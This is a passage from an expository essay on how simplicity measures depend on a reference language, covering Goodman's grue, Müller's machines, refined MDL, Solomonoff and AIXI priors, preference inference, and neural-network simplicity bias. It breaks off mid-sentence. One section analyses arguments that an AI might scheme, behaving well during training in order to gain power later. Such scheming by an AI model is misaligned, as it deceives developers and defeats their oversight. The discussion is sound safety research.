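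The argument is sound about growth, but growth does not decide between green and grue. Two theories of about a million bits each could differ only in that one contains the green law for emeralds and the other spells out the grue law. The grue law's extra 28 bits are less than 0.003% of either theory's length, but under a simplicity prior they make the green theory 268 million times as probable as the other. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds, and does not claim to have solved the riddle. He considers why "green" goes with "the grain of the world" and "grue" against it to be a question about the world, and does not think we should expect an analysis of language to answer it.

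### The search for a neutral machine

The definition of "grue" took 40 bits in a language that already had GREEN and BLUE. In a language that has GRUE and BLEEN instead, "grue" needs no definition, but defining "green" means sending DEFINE, a blank name and IF FIRST-SEEN BEFORE 2030 THEN GRUE ELSE BLEEN, which also takes 40 bits. Counting definitions therefore favours whatever terms the listener already has. It stops people from making their conclusion look short by coining a term in the middle of an argument, but it doesn't help us choose between two communities that each grew up with their own words.

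A neutral reference machine would settle the matter, but Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, points out that choosing the simplest machine starts a regress, because we would need a measure of simplicity to choose our measure of simplicity. Using the laws of physics as the reference leads to the same regress if physicists chose those laws for their simplicity.

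Müller explores the idea that unnatural machines may be hard to imitate in general. The rigged machine V can imitate the ordinary machine U after reading a single bit, while U needs about a million bits to imitate V. Müller therefore considers a random walk among universal machines, which can start at any of them. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit. From then on it behaves like some machine, possibly a different one, and the walk moves there. (If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one.) Suppose that, in the long run, the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it began. These shares would form a stationary distribution and measure how natural each machine is. V would presumably get a tiny share. Averaging over all the machines, weighted by these shares, would then give every string a probability that didn't depend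 on anyone's choice of machine.

Müller proves that no such distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless chain of machines in which M1 reads one bit, M2 reads two, and so on. If all the bits a machine reads are 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine; otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of moving along the chain is 1/2 at first, then 3/4, then 7/8. The product of all these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M1 has at least that chance of following the chain forever. Because every universal machine can imitate M1, a walk that starts elsewhere can also reach M1 and then follow the chain forever. The long-run share of every machine is therefore zero.

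Some smaller collections of machines do have stationary distributions. In Müller's example, every machine resets to one fixed universal machine whenever a certain word appears in its input, but somebody has to choose the machine and the word. Anyone can also take such a collection and rename its outputs by a reversible, computable rule. There is as much reason to call the new collection natural as the old one, and it can give the same strings different probabilities. Grue is such a renaming. In a file that lists emeralds by date and colour, it swaps "green" and "blue" in every entry from 2030 on, and a computer can easily make and undo the swap.

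Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constant must fail, because renaming is always possible. The proof covers random walks among machines, and the broader claim is argued by analogy. The argument is convincing against any method that treats all encodings alike. Someone with an independent reason to prefer one encoding could resist it, but would then be relying on something besides length.

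Bauwens and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's requirement for the reference machine, though stricter than Kolmogorov's, rules out no measure of complexity. Kolmogorov required only that the machine be optimal, meaning that no other machine's descriptions are shorter by more than a constant. Solomonoff required it to be universal, meaning that adding a fixed prefix to the input makes it imitate any other machine exactly. Some optimal machines are not universal, such as one that accepts only programs of even length. But for every optimal machine, there is a universal one that gives every string exactly the same complexity. Bauwens and colleagues construct it using programs that begin with a long run of zeros. If the run is long enough, such a program is never the shortest for its output, because the run itself has a shorter description. They can therefore place a whole universal machine behind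 the run without changing the length of any shortest program. The same result holds for several variants of the definition that use prefix codes, although the question is open for one variant. Universal machines can still differ from each other, since some give every string an even complexity and others give every string an odd one.

*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* recommends adding up the weights of all the programs for a hypothesis. This keeps arbitrary conventions from adding to the hypothesis's measured complexity, but V still gives more than half the weight to the string it favours.

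People could agree on a machine. Levin, Gregory Chaitin and Tromp have all proposed specific ones, but Bauwens and colleagues believe that nobody else has made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) expresses the hope that "natural" programming languages will agree closely, which would make the choice among them unimportant. Someone would still have to decide which languages are natural. Bauwens and colleagues also suggest that large language models might supply the reference probabilities, but add that people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

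Some purposes don't require a neutral machine. Bauwens and colleagues show how a mathematician can build a machine to suit a particular proof by giving 10-bit codewords to, say, a hundred useful functions. Everything else then takes at most 10 bits more to describe than on the original machine. V was built the same way, but here the method is harmless because the theorem doesn't depend on which machine the mathematician used.

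### One code for a whole set of hypotheses

Statisticians can avoid the problem of naming individual hypotheses by assigning a single code to a whole set of them, as refined MDL does. Its standard code is based on normalized maximum likelihood (NML). For any data D, let P_best(D) be the highest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives to D. The length of D is then

−log2 P_best(D) + log2 (sum of P_best over all the data that could have occurred).

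The second term is refined MDL's complexity penalty.

Suppose a coin is flipped twice and the set includes every degree of bias. For two heads, the best-fitting coin always lands heads and gives the data a probability of 1. For two tails, a coin that always lands tails does the same. For one head and one tail, the best fit is a fair coin, which gives each order a probability of 1/4. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, so the penalty is log2 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. Dividing the four probabilities by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to 1, so by Kraft's inequality a matching code exists.

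For 100 flips the penalty is 3.7 bits, and a record with 90 heads takes about 51 bits in total. Sending the number of heads first takes about as many, but NML leaves no codewords for the two conjurors to reassign. Grünwald and Roos justify NML by its worst case, since no code can guarantee fewer extra bits compared with the hypothesis that turns out to fit best.

The formula does not depend on how we label the hypotheses. We can describe a coin by its chance of heads or by the odds of heads to tails, and the best fit to each possible record of tosses stays the same. Grünwald notes that this is true of every continuous one-to-one change of parameters.

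The same feature makes NML neutral between green and grue. A set with only one hypothesis has a penalty of zero, because the probabilities that a single hypothesis gives to all possible data add up to 1. The green law alone and the grue law alone therefore have the same penalty, and they fit every emerald examined before 2030 equally well. NML removes the 28-bit gap in both languages, along with any preference for green. If both laws are in one set and colours are misread 10% of the time, the penalty is log2 1.8, or 0.85 bits, after one emerald has been examined past that date. With more emeralds it approaches 1 bit, the amount needed to pick one of two hypotheses.

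The user still has to choose the sets. Grünwald illustrates this with sequences of 0s and 1s in which each symbol may depend on the one before. A statistician who wants a simpler subset would usually take the sequences in which every symbol is independent, so that the only parameter is how often 1 appears. Another subset also has one parameter, which is how often a symbol repeats the one before it. For a sequence of ten 0s followed by ten 1s, NML with the first subset uses about 23 bits, more than the 20 bits of a plain list, and the best-fitting hypothesis gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. With the second subset it uses about 9 bits, and the best fit gives a 95% chance of another 1. An analyst who lists both subsets will choose the second, but an analyst who thinks only in terms of how often 1 appears will never consider it.

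When the penalty would otherwise be infinite, users also have to choose a weighting over the hypotheses, which statisticians call a luckiness function. Grünwald and Roos explain that it determines for which data the user will be "lucky" and get good results from a small sample. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) points out that cutting off a parameter's range amounts to giving everything outside it a weight of zero. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) notes that the resulting complexity depends on the function the user picks, and proposes choosing the best function from a family by a fixed criterion. Grünwald and Roos prefer to let the first few observations set the weights. Both rules reduce the user's discretion, but someone still has to choose the family or decide how many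 observations to set aside.

Grünwald considers the remaining arbitrariness "infinitely milder" than the freedom to give any hypothesis any codeword. He also argues that it is unavoidable, since every method that selects both a model and its parameters has to divide up the possibilities somehow. The only alternative, treating every hypothesis in a huge set alike, leads to extreme overfitting.

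## Simplicity priors for AI and the choice of reference language

Several theories in AI are meant to cover anything a computer could express, so they cannot start by listing a few sets of hypotheses to compare, as a statistician can. They rely instead on a simplicity prior, and therefore on a reference language. How much a bad choice of language matters depends on whether the system only predicts or also acts.

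### Predicting the next bit

Solomonoff's theory treats all evidence as a string of bits and asks which bit comes next. Suppose a universal machine U reads random bits, each set by a fair coin, and prints as it goes. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that U's output begins with x:

M_U(x) = sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that make U print a string beginning with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and each program ends at the last bit U has to read to print x. To predict the next bit, we compare M_U(x0) with M_U(x1), the probabilities of the two ways x could continue, and choose the more probable one.

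If a deterministic program generates the sequence, this rule makes at most K errors, where K is the length of the shortest such program on U. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites this bound, which has a simple proof. The shortest program alone gives every beginning of the sequence a prior of at least 2^-K. Whenever the rule predicts the wrong bit, the right bit had at most half of the probability, so each error at least halves the prior of the string seen so far. K + 1 errors would therefore push that prior below the minimum of 2^-K.

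The choice of machine affects the bound through K. If a 40-bit program generates the colours of all emeralds, the predictor gets at most 40 emeralds wrong, however many it sees. On a machine that needs another 10,000 bits for the same program, the limit is 10,040. The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors happen. A predictor whose machine favours grue can be right about every emerald until 2030 and make its first mistake then.

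Two predictors whose priors use different reference machines eventually agree as they see more of the same data. By the invariance theorem, each prior gives any string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so neither rules out anything the other allows. A standard theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that their probabilities for all future data converge, except on a set of data sequences to which both give probability zero.

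Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for a short string, we can choose a machine that predicts any continuation we like. They propose putting existing knowledge, ideally all of science, in front of the string so that it is always long. Even with a long string, the prediction can still depend on the machine. A machine W could work like U except that it swaps "green" and "blue" in every emerald record from 2030 on. A user of U and a user of W who both have the entire scientific record up to 2029 will still expect emeralds to be different colours in 2031. Enough data will make their users' predictions agree for any two given machines, but no fixed amount is enough for every pair.

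### Convergence or computability

A separate objection to Solomonoff's theory is that no program can compute M_U. The usual reply is to approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Longer searches give closer approximations. But this reply undermines the reply that appeals to convergence.

The reason is a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor p that a computer can run, it builds a sequence D that p predicts badly. D starts with 0, and each later bit is whichever one p gives the lower probability, given the sequence so far. A program can generate D by running p, so D is computable. But p never gives the next bit of D a probability above 1/2. The probability that p assigns to the first n bits therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, and p assigns zero to D as a whole.

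Let q be a second predictor that gives D a prior weight of 1% and otherwise follows p. If the data come from D, then after 20 bits q assigns more than 99.9% probability to D being the source, while p still assigns each new bit a probability of at most 1/2. More data only reinforces the disagreement. The convergence theorem doesn't apply here, because p assigns zero probability to an outcome that q gives a positive probability.

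Defenders of the theory therefore face a dilemma, because nobody can compute the priors that are guaranteed to converge. People can compute approximations, but these aren't guaranteed to converge, even if everyone starts from the same machine. Requiring the approximations to agree about what is impossible would restore the guarantee, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, even though the theory was supposed to be able to learn any computable pattern.

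One could answer that one really believes the uncomputable prior and uses approximations only to calculate with it. But it is unclear what would make it true that a physical person or machine has a prior it cannot compute.

The dilemma is less worrying in practice than the emerald problem, because D is built to defeat one predictor, and two sensible approximations may well agree on every sequence anyone will meet. But the defence of Solomonoff's prior as objective rested on a guarantee that computable versions lack.

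### An agent that never finds out

A predictor learns the right answer whatever it guesses, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. This difference matters for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, where later rewards count for less. Leike and Hutter show that the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI without further assumptions about the machine used to define simplicity.

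Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent can press a left lever that gives a reward of 0.1 each time or a right lever that gives 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The following steps produce a prior that keeps the agent pressing the left lever.

1. Pick a policy for the agent to be stuck with, in this case "always press left".
2. Define a trap environment. As long as the agent presses left, the trap behaves exactly as an ordinary simplicity prior would predict. Once the agent presses right, it pays nothing ever again.
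3. Mix the trap with the ordinary prior, giving the trap 100 times as much weight. The mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is as universal as the ordinary prior.
4. Let the agent press left. The trap and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so no evidence changes the odds of 100 to 1.
5. Compare the levers. If the agent presses right, there is a 99% chance that it gets nothing from then on, and otherwise it gets at most 1 each time. The expected reward is below 0.01. The left lever has been paying 0.1, so the agent presses left again.

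The agent will never discover that the right lever gives a reward of 0.9, because it stops pulling the left lever only if it comes to expect less than about 0.01 from it. The same construction works for any policy that a computer can follow. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI playing a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. It is stuck with a policy of getting every third bit right, which is worse than it would do by tossing a coin.

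The dogmatic machine is close to an ordinary one when measured by translation constants. With these odds, it needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the interpreter mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the odds, and "always press left" is a short policy. Those 7 bits raise a predictor's maximum number of errors by only 7, but they make the agent press the wrong lever for its whole life.

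Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Its reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment. The agent expects the same results whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss because the number of scrambling bits has to match the agent's lifetime, and every program on it must be at least that long.

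These results also affect a proposed definition of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter suggested scoring an agent by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity:

Intelligence of agent π = sum over environments ν of (weight of ν) × (expected reward of π in ν)

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the score and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score. We can also keep AIXI's machine fixed and change the one used for the score. Suppose the new machine gives 99% of the weight to an environment where the reward depends only on the agent's first action. The reward is 0 forever if AIXI would take that action and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For a suitable machine, even an agent that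 does nothing gets very close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

They regard the dogmatic machine as unnatural, but have no definition of "natural" that would exclude it, and they note that Müller's search for one failed. Requiring short interpreters to and from some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen, and a dogmatic machine with a simple policy might meet this requirement.

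A more promising remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine it uses. To do so, it has to take some actions it considers likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This standard is also weak, since an agent can meet it by walking into an inescapable trap, where no action is better than another.

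### What does Ana want?

AIXI receives its rewards from outside. Some researchers instead want AI systems to work out what people value by watching what they do, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. The system infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. People make mistakes, so the system must also infer a planner, the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether the simplest combination of planner and reward function that reproduces the behaviour will be the right one.

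They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching cannot help. Suppose Ana leaves home ten minutes too late every morning. Most people would say she wants to be punctual but underestimates how long the journey takes. The table gives this explanation and four others that fit her behavior equally well.

| What Ana wants | How Ana chooses |
|---|---|
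| To be punctual | Sensibly, but with a poor sense of time |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed routine that ignores wants |
| To do exactly what Ana does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what Ana does at each moment | Always takes the worst option |
| To be late | With the first planner turned upside down, so that it pursues the opposite of what Ana wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann show why a simplicity prior doesn't rule out the odd combinations. Applying the planner to the reward function produces Ana's behaviour, so no combination that fits can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Given that description, a few more instructions are enough to build the second, third and fourth rows. For the third, the instructions are to score whatever Ana does as 1 and everything else as 0, and then to choose the highest score. These three explanations are therefore close to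 the shortest possible. The last row needs only two minus signs added to the first, one for the planner and one for the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that all of this depends on the language. The result is false in a language where the single digit 0 stands for the intended explanation and all the others are extremely long. They therefore consider only "c-reasonable" languages, in which none of the four conversions (into the second, third or fourth row, or by adding the two minus signs) lengthens any explanation by more than c bits. They call a language reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough".

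The proof relies heavily on this condition, which requires only that the language can briefly express things like a loop, a comparison and a minus sign. Someone could also add a word for the intended explanation to an ordinary language. The conversions could use the new word too, so the other rows would remain short, but the intended explanation would now be the shortest by a few symbols. But nobody can define the word without already knowing what Ana wants and how Ana's judgement goes wrong.

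A difference of a few bits can still matter under a simplicity prior. If a minus sign takes 4 bits, the first and last rows differ by at most 8 bits, which can mean odds of 256 to 1. The proof does not establish which of the two rows has the higher prior probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. An account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, people would pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. This variation is good evidence that such judgements contain information that the behaviour does not. The long failure to find a simple formula for human rationality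 is weaker evidence, which they call indicative but not a proof.

They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot learn these from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, or they would not agree so often about why Ana is late.

### Architecture as a language

Unlike AIXI, neural networks can be run in practice, and they also have something like a reference language. A network's architecture, the fixed set of operations that turns its weights and an input into an output, corresponds to the machine. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, correspond to the program. The network's prior for a function is the share of random weight settings that produce that function.

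Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used small networks that take seven bits as input and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, with about 3 × 10^38 possible lists. They measured a function's complexity by how short a standard data-compression method could make its list. They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights.

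In typical networks, a function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity K, roughly as 2^-K. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancelled, and the networks were about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. This is still a strong preference for simplicity, because almost all functions are complex.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by changing only the distribution of the initial weights. In networks whose units apply the tanh function, they made that distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this no longer offset the greater number of complex functions. Even a slightly slower fall in probability can make complex functions more probable in total. If probability fell as 2^-0.9K instead of 2^-K, functions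 of complexity 100 would together be 512 times as probable as functions of complexity 10.

The change affected what the networks learned. The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the test. The ordinary network made far fewer errors than the one with widely spread initial weights when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Widening the initial weights also made larger networks worse at classifying images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

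These measurements still depend on a choice of language. The compression method works on the 128 answers in a particular order, and listing them in a shuffled order would make many of the functions that the network favours look complex. Mingard and colleagues got similar results with other measures of complexity, so the finding does not depend on one compressor. The networks favour functions that are simple by several measures that people find natural, and many real tasks are simple by those measures too.

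A mathematical result suggests that part of the match comes from stacking layers. In a talk abstract, *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (London Institute, 2026), the physicist Thomas Fink reports a proof that, in a simplified machine, adding layers moves output probabilities towards an exponential decline with complexity.

Another part of the architecture that matters is the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to its input. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for better activation functions on more than 20 datasets. One process trained a network with a fixed activation function, and another adjusted the function to improve results on data held back from training. The researchers measured a trained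 network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls between one training example and another.

For sorting images into classes, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU and its smooth variants. But when the same networks had to give the label as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, the new activation functions clearly helped, and more complex solutions were more accurate. The two tasks used the same images and labels, and differed only in the form of the answer.

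Activation functions also affected which of two patterns a network learned. Teney and colleagues made collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit alone and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Tuning the activation function for one half of the collage shifted the network towards that half, although with long training it drifted back to the simpler features.

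The closest parallel to a new word comes from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. For this task, the search found an activation function similar to a sine wave, and the network learned about ten times as fast with it as with ReLU. Repeating patterns are easier to build from waves than from the straight segments ReLU provides.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, that such changes to a transformer can help one task at the expense of others. They replaced two of its standard functions with ones tuned to a particular dataset. The tuned versions learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast. Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between closely related ones such as adding numbers written forwards and backwards, and many of the tuned versions did worse than a standard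 transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for. On English text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better. The standard transformer seems to be a good general-purpose reference language for text but a poor one for arithmetic.

### Are some goals too simple to avoid?

Some researchers use simplicity to predict what an advanced AI system will want. They are concerned about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, examines a version of the argument that draws on Evan Hubinger's work. A great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, because power is useful for almost any goal. If training favours simple goals, it can select the simplest of these. A model that sincerely wants what its developers intended must have one particular goal, which may be complicated.

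Carlsmith separates three meanings of "simple". The first is based on the length of the model's algorithm when written in a programming language such as Python. This length depends on the language, and Carlsmith doubts that we can always ignore the translation constant. The second, "parameter simplicity", depends on how many of the network's own parameters the algorithm takes up. In the third, "simple" just means "probable in advance", so the claim that simple goals are more probable is true by definition and uninformative.

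Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity because it avoids the choice of an arbitrary language and concerns a resource that training has to use economically. Parameters that a goal does not need can do something else that earns reward. Parameter simplicity is still relative to a language, though, because the number of parameters a task needs depends on the architecture. Teney and colleagues found that on some tasks a tuned transformer kept its accuracy with fewer parameters than a standard one. But for predicting the result of training, the relevant language is the network's own, so we don't need a neutral one. The drawback is that people do not think in that language, so their sense of which goals are simple is weak evidence.

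Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. The actual saving would be smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to fake it. A simpler goal can reduce only the extra parameters needed to make a concept the model already has into its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

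Carlsmith concludes that the advantage may be very small, but this depends on how training responds to length. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, saving 50 out of a trillion is negligible. If training instead favours goals in proportion to 2^-L, where L is their length in bits, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about a million billion to one. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this exponential preference, and report that ordinary training selects functions with about the same probabilities as random sampling among those that fit the data. But they studied functions of a few bits, and their results don't establish whether the goals of a large model follow the same rule.

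How simple a schemer looks also depends on whether we describe its behaviour or its goal. Its behaviour is to do what the developers want until it has a good opportunity, and then do something else. That rule resembles grue and is longer than "do what the developers want". A description of its goal can be short, such as "maximize hydrogen", Carlsmith's toy example of a very simple goal. This description doesn't have to spell out the good behaviour in training, which follows from the goal and the model's understanding of its situation. The argument for scheming assumes that the network's language is more like the one that describes goals, with a separate place for them. Carlsmith questions this assumption and points out that the reasoning a schemer has to do may require extra parameters.

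A related argument relies on counting instead of length. Its general form, as described in *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour, so we should expect a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet networks routinely do well on new data.

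One reply is that people worked for years to find methods that prevent overfitting, and nobody has done the same for scheming. Networks' success today doesn't show that overfitting was never reasonable to expect. The networks with widely spread weights support this reply, since they fit their training data perfectly and still did badly on the test.

Another reply is that the argument should count settings of the weights rather than goals. In the seven-bit experiments, treating every function as equally likely predicts failure, but giving every setting of the weights its actual probability predicts success. Belrose and Pope's objection is therefore convincing against anyone who treats every goal as equally likely, but it does not refute an argument based on how many settings of the weights lead to each goal. That argument would require estimating those numbers for a realistic model, which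 can't be done by listing the goals that people can think of.

Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favored simple goals, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith finds this implausible, which gives some reason to doubt that the preference for simplicity is so strong. This result might be avoided if training makes the concepts it uses often, such as gold, simpler for the network to pursue, but then the intended goal would become simpler too, because training also uses it often.

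## What could make one vocabulary better than another

We cannot use length to choose a language. Muhlstein (2020) points out in *The Relativity of Induction* that whichever universal language we measure with comes out as the simplest. Anyone who thinks "green" is a better term than "grue" therefore needs a reason other than length. Philosophers and learning theorists have proposed several, some of which apply to terms and others to hypotheses or sets of hypotheses.

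### Terms with a history

Goodman's own answer was to look at how people have used the terms. People have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue", so "green" is far more entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but disagree about new cases, Goodman's rule is to drop the one whose terms are less entrenched, which here is the grue law.

Goodman's entrenchment rule has to count how often people have actually used a term in predictions. Counting successful predictions would not favor "green" over "grue", because every correct prediction before 2030 that an emerald would be green was also a correct prediction that it would be grue. Entrenchment therefore depends on speakers' habits rather than on emeralds, and in a community that had always said "grue", the same rule would reject the law that all emeralds are green. Goodman did not see this as a flaw,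 because he thought that becoming entrenched is what makes a term the right one.

Critics object that the rule favours habit and would keep out good new terms. "Quark", for example, had no history when physicists coined it in the 1960s. Goodman replied that the rule applies only when hypotheses conflict, so it does not affect a new term that has no established rival. He added that a new term can inherit standing from a broader one. People have long made predictions about one chemical element after another, so the name of a newly found element already has some standing.

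Scorzato still finds the rule unworkable. It is unclear whether a thousand experiments at home count for as much as one at the CERN particle laboratory that took twenty years to prepare. Even when the count is clear, the rule can favor the wrong theory, because an old theory with a long list of patches would beat a simple new one. Inheritance does not solve this problem, since the old theory's terms will usually have inherited more. The rule therefore helps least when old and new theories compete to explain the same facts, which is when scientists most need guidance.

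### Real divisions

Another answer is that some terms match divisions that exist in the world however we describe it. The philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Natural Kinds* (1969), held that green emeralds resemble each other more than grue ones do, and that we can generalize about things that form a kind. Lewis's perfectly natural properties, introduced earlier as a way to rule out the predicate F, are a stricter version. These are a few fundamental properties, such as mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of them.

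By this standard, a community that had always said "grue" would have worse terms than ours. But green is not fundamental either, because a physical definition of it would have to cover light, surfaces and perhaps eyes. A definition of "grue" would need all of that, plus the same for blue, plus a date. So green is more natural than grue, but both are much less natural than mass and charge.

It is hard to see how anyone could know which divisions are real. Quine argued that natural selection tended to kill animals before breeding if their sense of similarity badly misled them, so the sense we inherited probably matches divisions that matter. This is a good reason to trust our eyes about ripe fruit, but it does not rule out grue, because all of that selection took place before 2030, and ancestors who sorted things by grue would have survived just as well.

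Lewis thought that physicists discover natural properties and laws together, by looking for the best overall theory. That is a reasonable account of what physicists do, but they rely on simplicity to decide which theory is best, so using natural properties to decide what counts as simple would be circular. If the only evidence that quarks are a natural kind is that our best theories mention them, we cannot use naturalness to choose those theories. Scorzato adds that one of the main tasks of science is to discover new kinds, which often look strange at first, as Einstein's concept of time did.

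### Regions without gaps

In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), Gärdenfors proposed testing a property by the shape of the region it covers in a conceptual space. Each thing is a point in this space, and the dimensions are the respects in which we compare things, such as hue, brightness, weight or time. Natural properties cover convex regions, which means that anything between two members is also a member.

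Grue fails this test. We can plot stones by the wavelength of their colour and the date they were first examined. A green stone at 530 nanometres, first examined at the start of 2029, is grue. So is a blue stone at 470 nanometres, first examined at the start of 2039. A stone at 518 nanometres, first examined at the start of 2031, lies a fifth of the way along the straight line between them. That stone is green but was examined too late to be grue. Green passes the test because every stone between two green stones is also green, whatever the dates.

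Critics can object that someone had to choose the axes. If we relabel the colour axis so that "green" and "blue" swap places in 2030, grue becomes an unbroken band and green splits in two. Defenders of the test can reply that, rather than choosing the dimensions of colour freely, psychologists can reconstruct them from people's judgements of which samples look alike, and these judgements don't depend on when a sample was first examined. That is a good reply for colours, but it makes the standard relative to creatures with senses like ours.

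The convexity test also leaves out much of science. Scorzato points out that nobody can measure or perceive the wave function of a quark, so any choice of distances between wave functions is too arbitrary to determine which regions are convex. The test is too weak as well, because we can state an absurd theory using only convex properties, for instance by combining a crude law with a long list of exceptions. The grue law is an example once we spell it out, since "green", "blue" and the date all pass the test. Convexity rules out the word "grue" but not the prediction, so we still need to count the length of the spelled-out law against it.

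### What an instrument can read

Scorzato's own proposal combines the two by requiring convexity only for measurements and using length to compare theories. No measurement is perfectly precise, so scientists report a value with an error range, such as 20 ± 1 °C. Someone who looked at a thermometer once and reported "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C" would have made a mistake. Scorzato therefore requires a single direct measurement to have one unbroken error range, or one unbroken box if it measures several quantities at once.

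Suppose we examine an emerald around midnight as 2030 begins. An instrument measures its colour as 530 nanometres, give or take 10, and a clock shows the time as midnight, give or take a second. On a chart of wavelength against time, this result is one small box. To translate it into grue and bleen, we need to know whether we examined the stone before midnight, which would make it grue, or after, which would make it bleen. The box splits into two separate pieces, one among the grue stones and one among the bleen stones. So we work out whether a stone is grue from its colour and the time, rather than measuring it directly. A grue speaker could report one big box that covers both pieces, but that would be a less precise measurement.

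The split occurs only around midnight, but if someone finds a drawer of green emeralds in 2035 with no record of when anyone first examined them, nobody can tell which are grue.

This lets Scorzato measure a theory's complexity without fixing a language. The measure is the length of the shortest formulation, in any language, that is logically equivalent to the theory and allows the same measurements with the same precision. Each formulation must also list the quantities it treats as directly measured and include enough to derive the others. For emeralds, the directly measured quantities are colour and date, so a theory that uses "grue" must include its definition. This makes the green law simpler, even for people who grew up saying "grue".

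Scorzato uses the Bielefeld conspiracy, a joke theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist, to show why odd terms are impractical. Its supporters have to say that people rarely lie, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. They could shorten this by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived there, and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use the new term throughout science as others use "people", they would need to ask everyone in every survey whether they had lived in Bielefeld, and nobody has collected that information.

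### A ball on a mushroom-shaped table

The same requirement is meant to rule out "Ξ = 0", the trick of writing a whole theory as one symbol. Scorzato's 2012 paper tests this on a ball rolling without friction on a billiard table shaped like a mushroom, with a curved cap and a rectangular stem. The ball's motion is chaotic, so tiny differences in where it starts soon become large ones. Written in ordinary terms, the law of motion takes about 35 characters, plus a few for the shape of the table.

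A much shorter law is possible if we describe the ball at every moment by the position and momentum it had at the start. Call this description ξ. It never changes, so the whole theory becomes "ξ = constant". There are then two ways to connect the theory to measurements:

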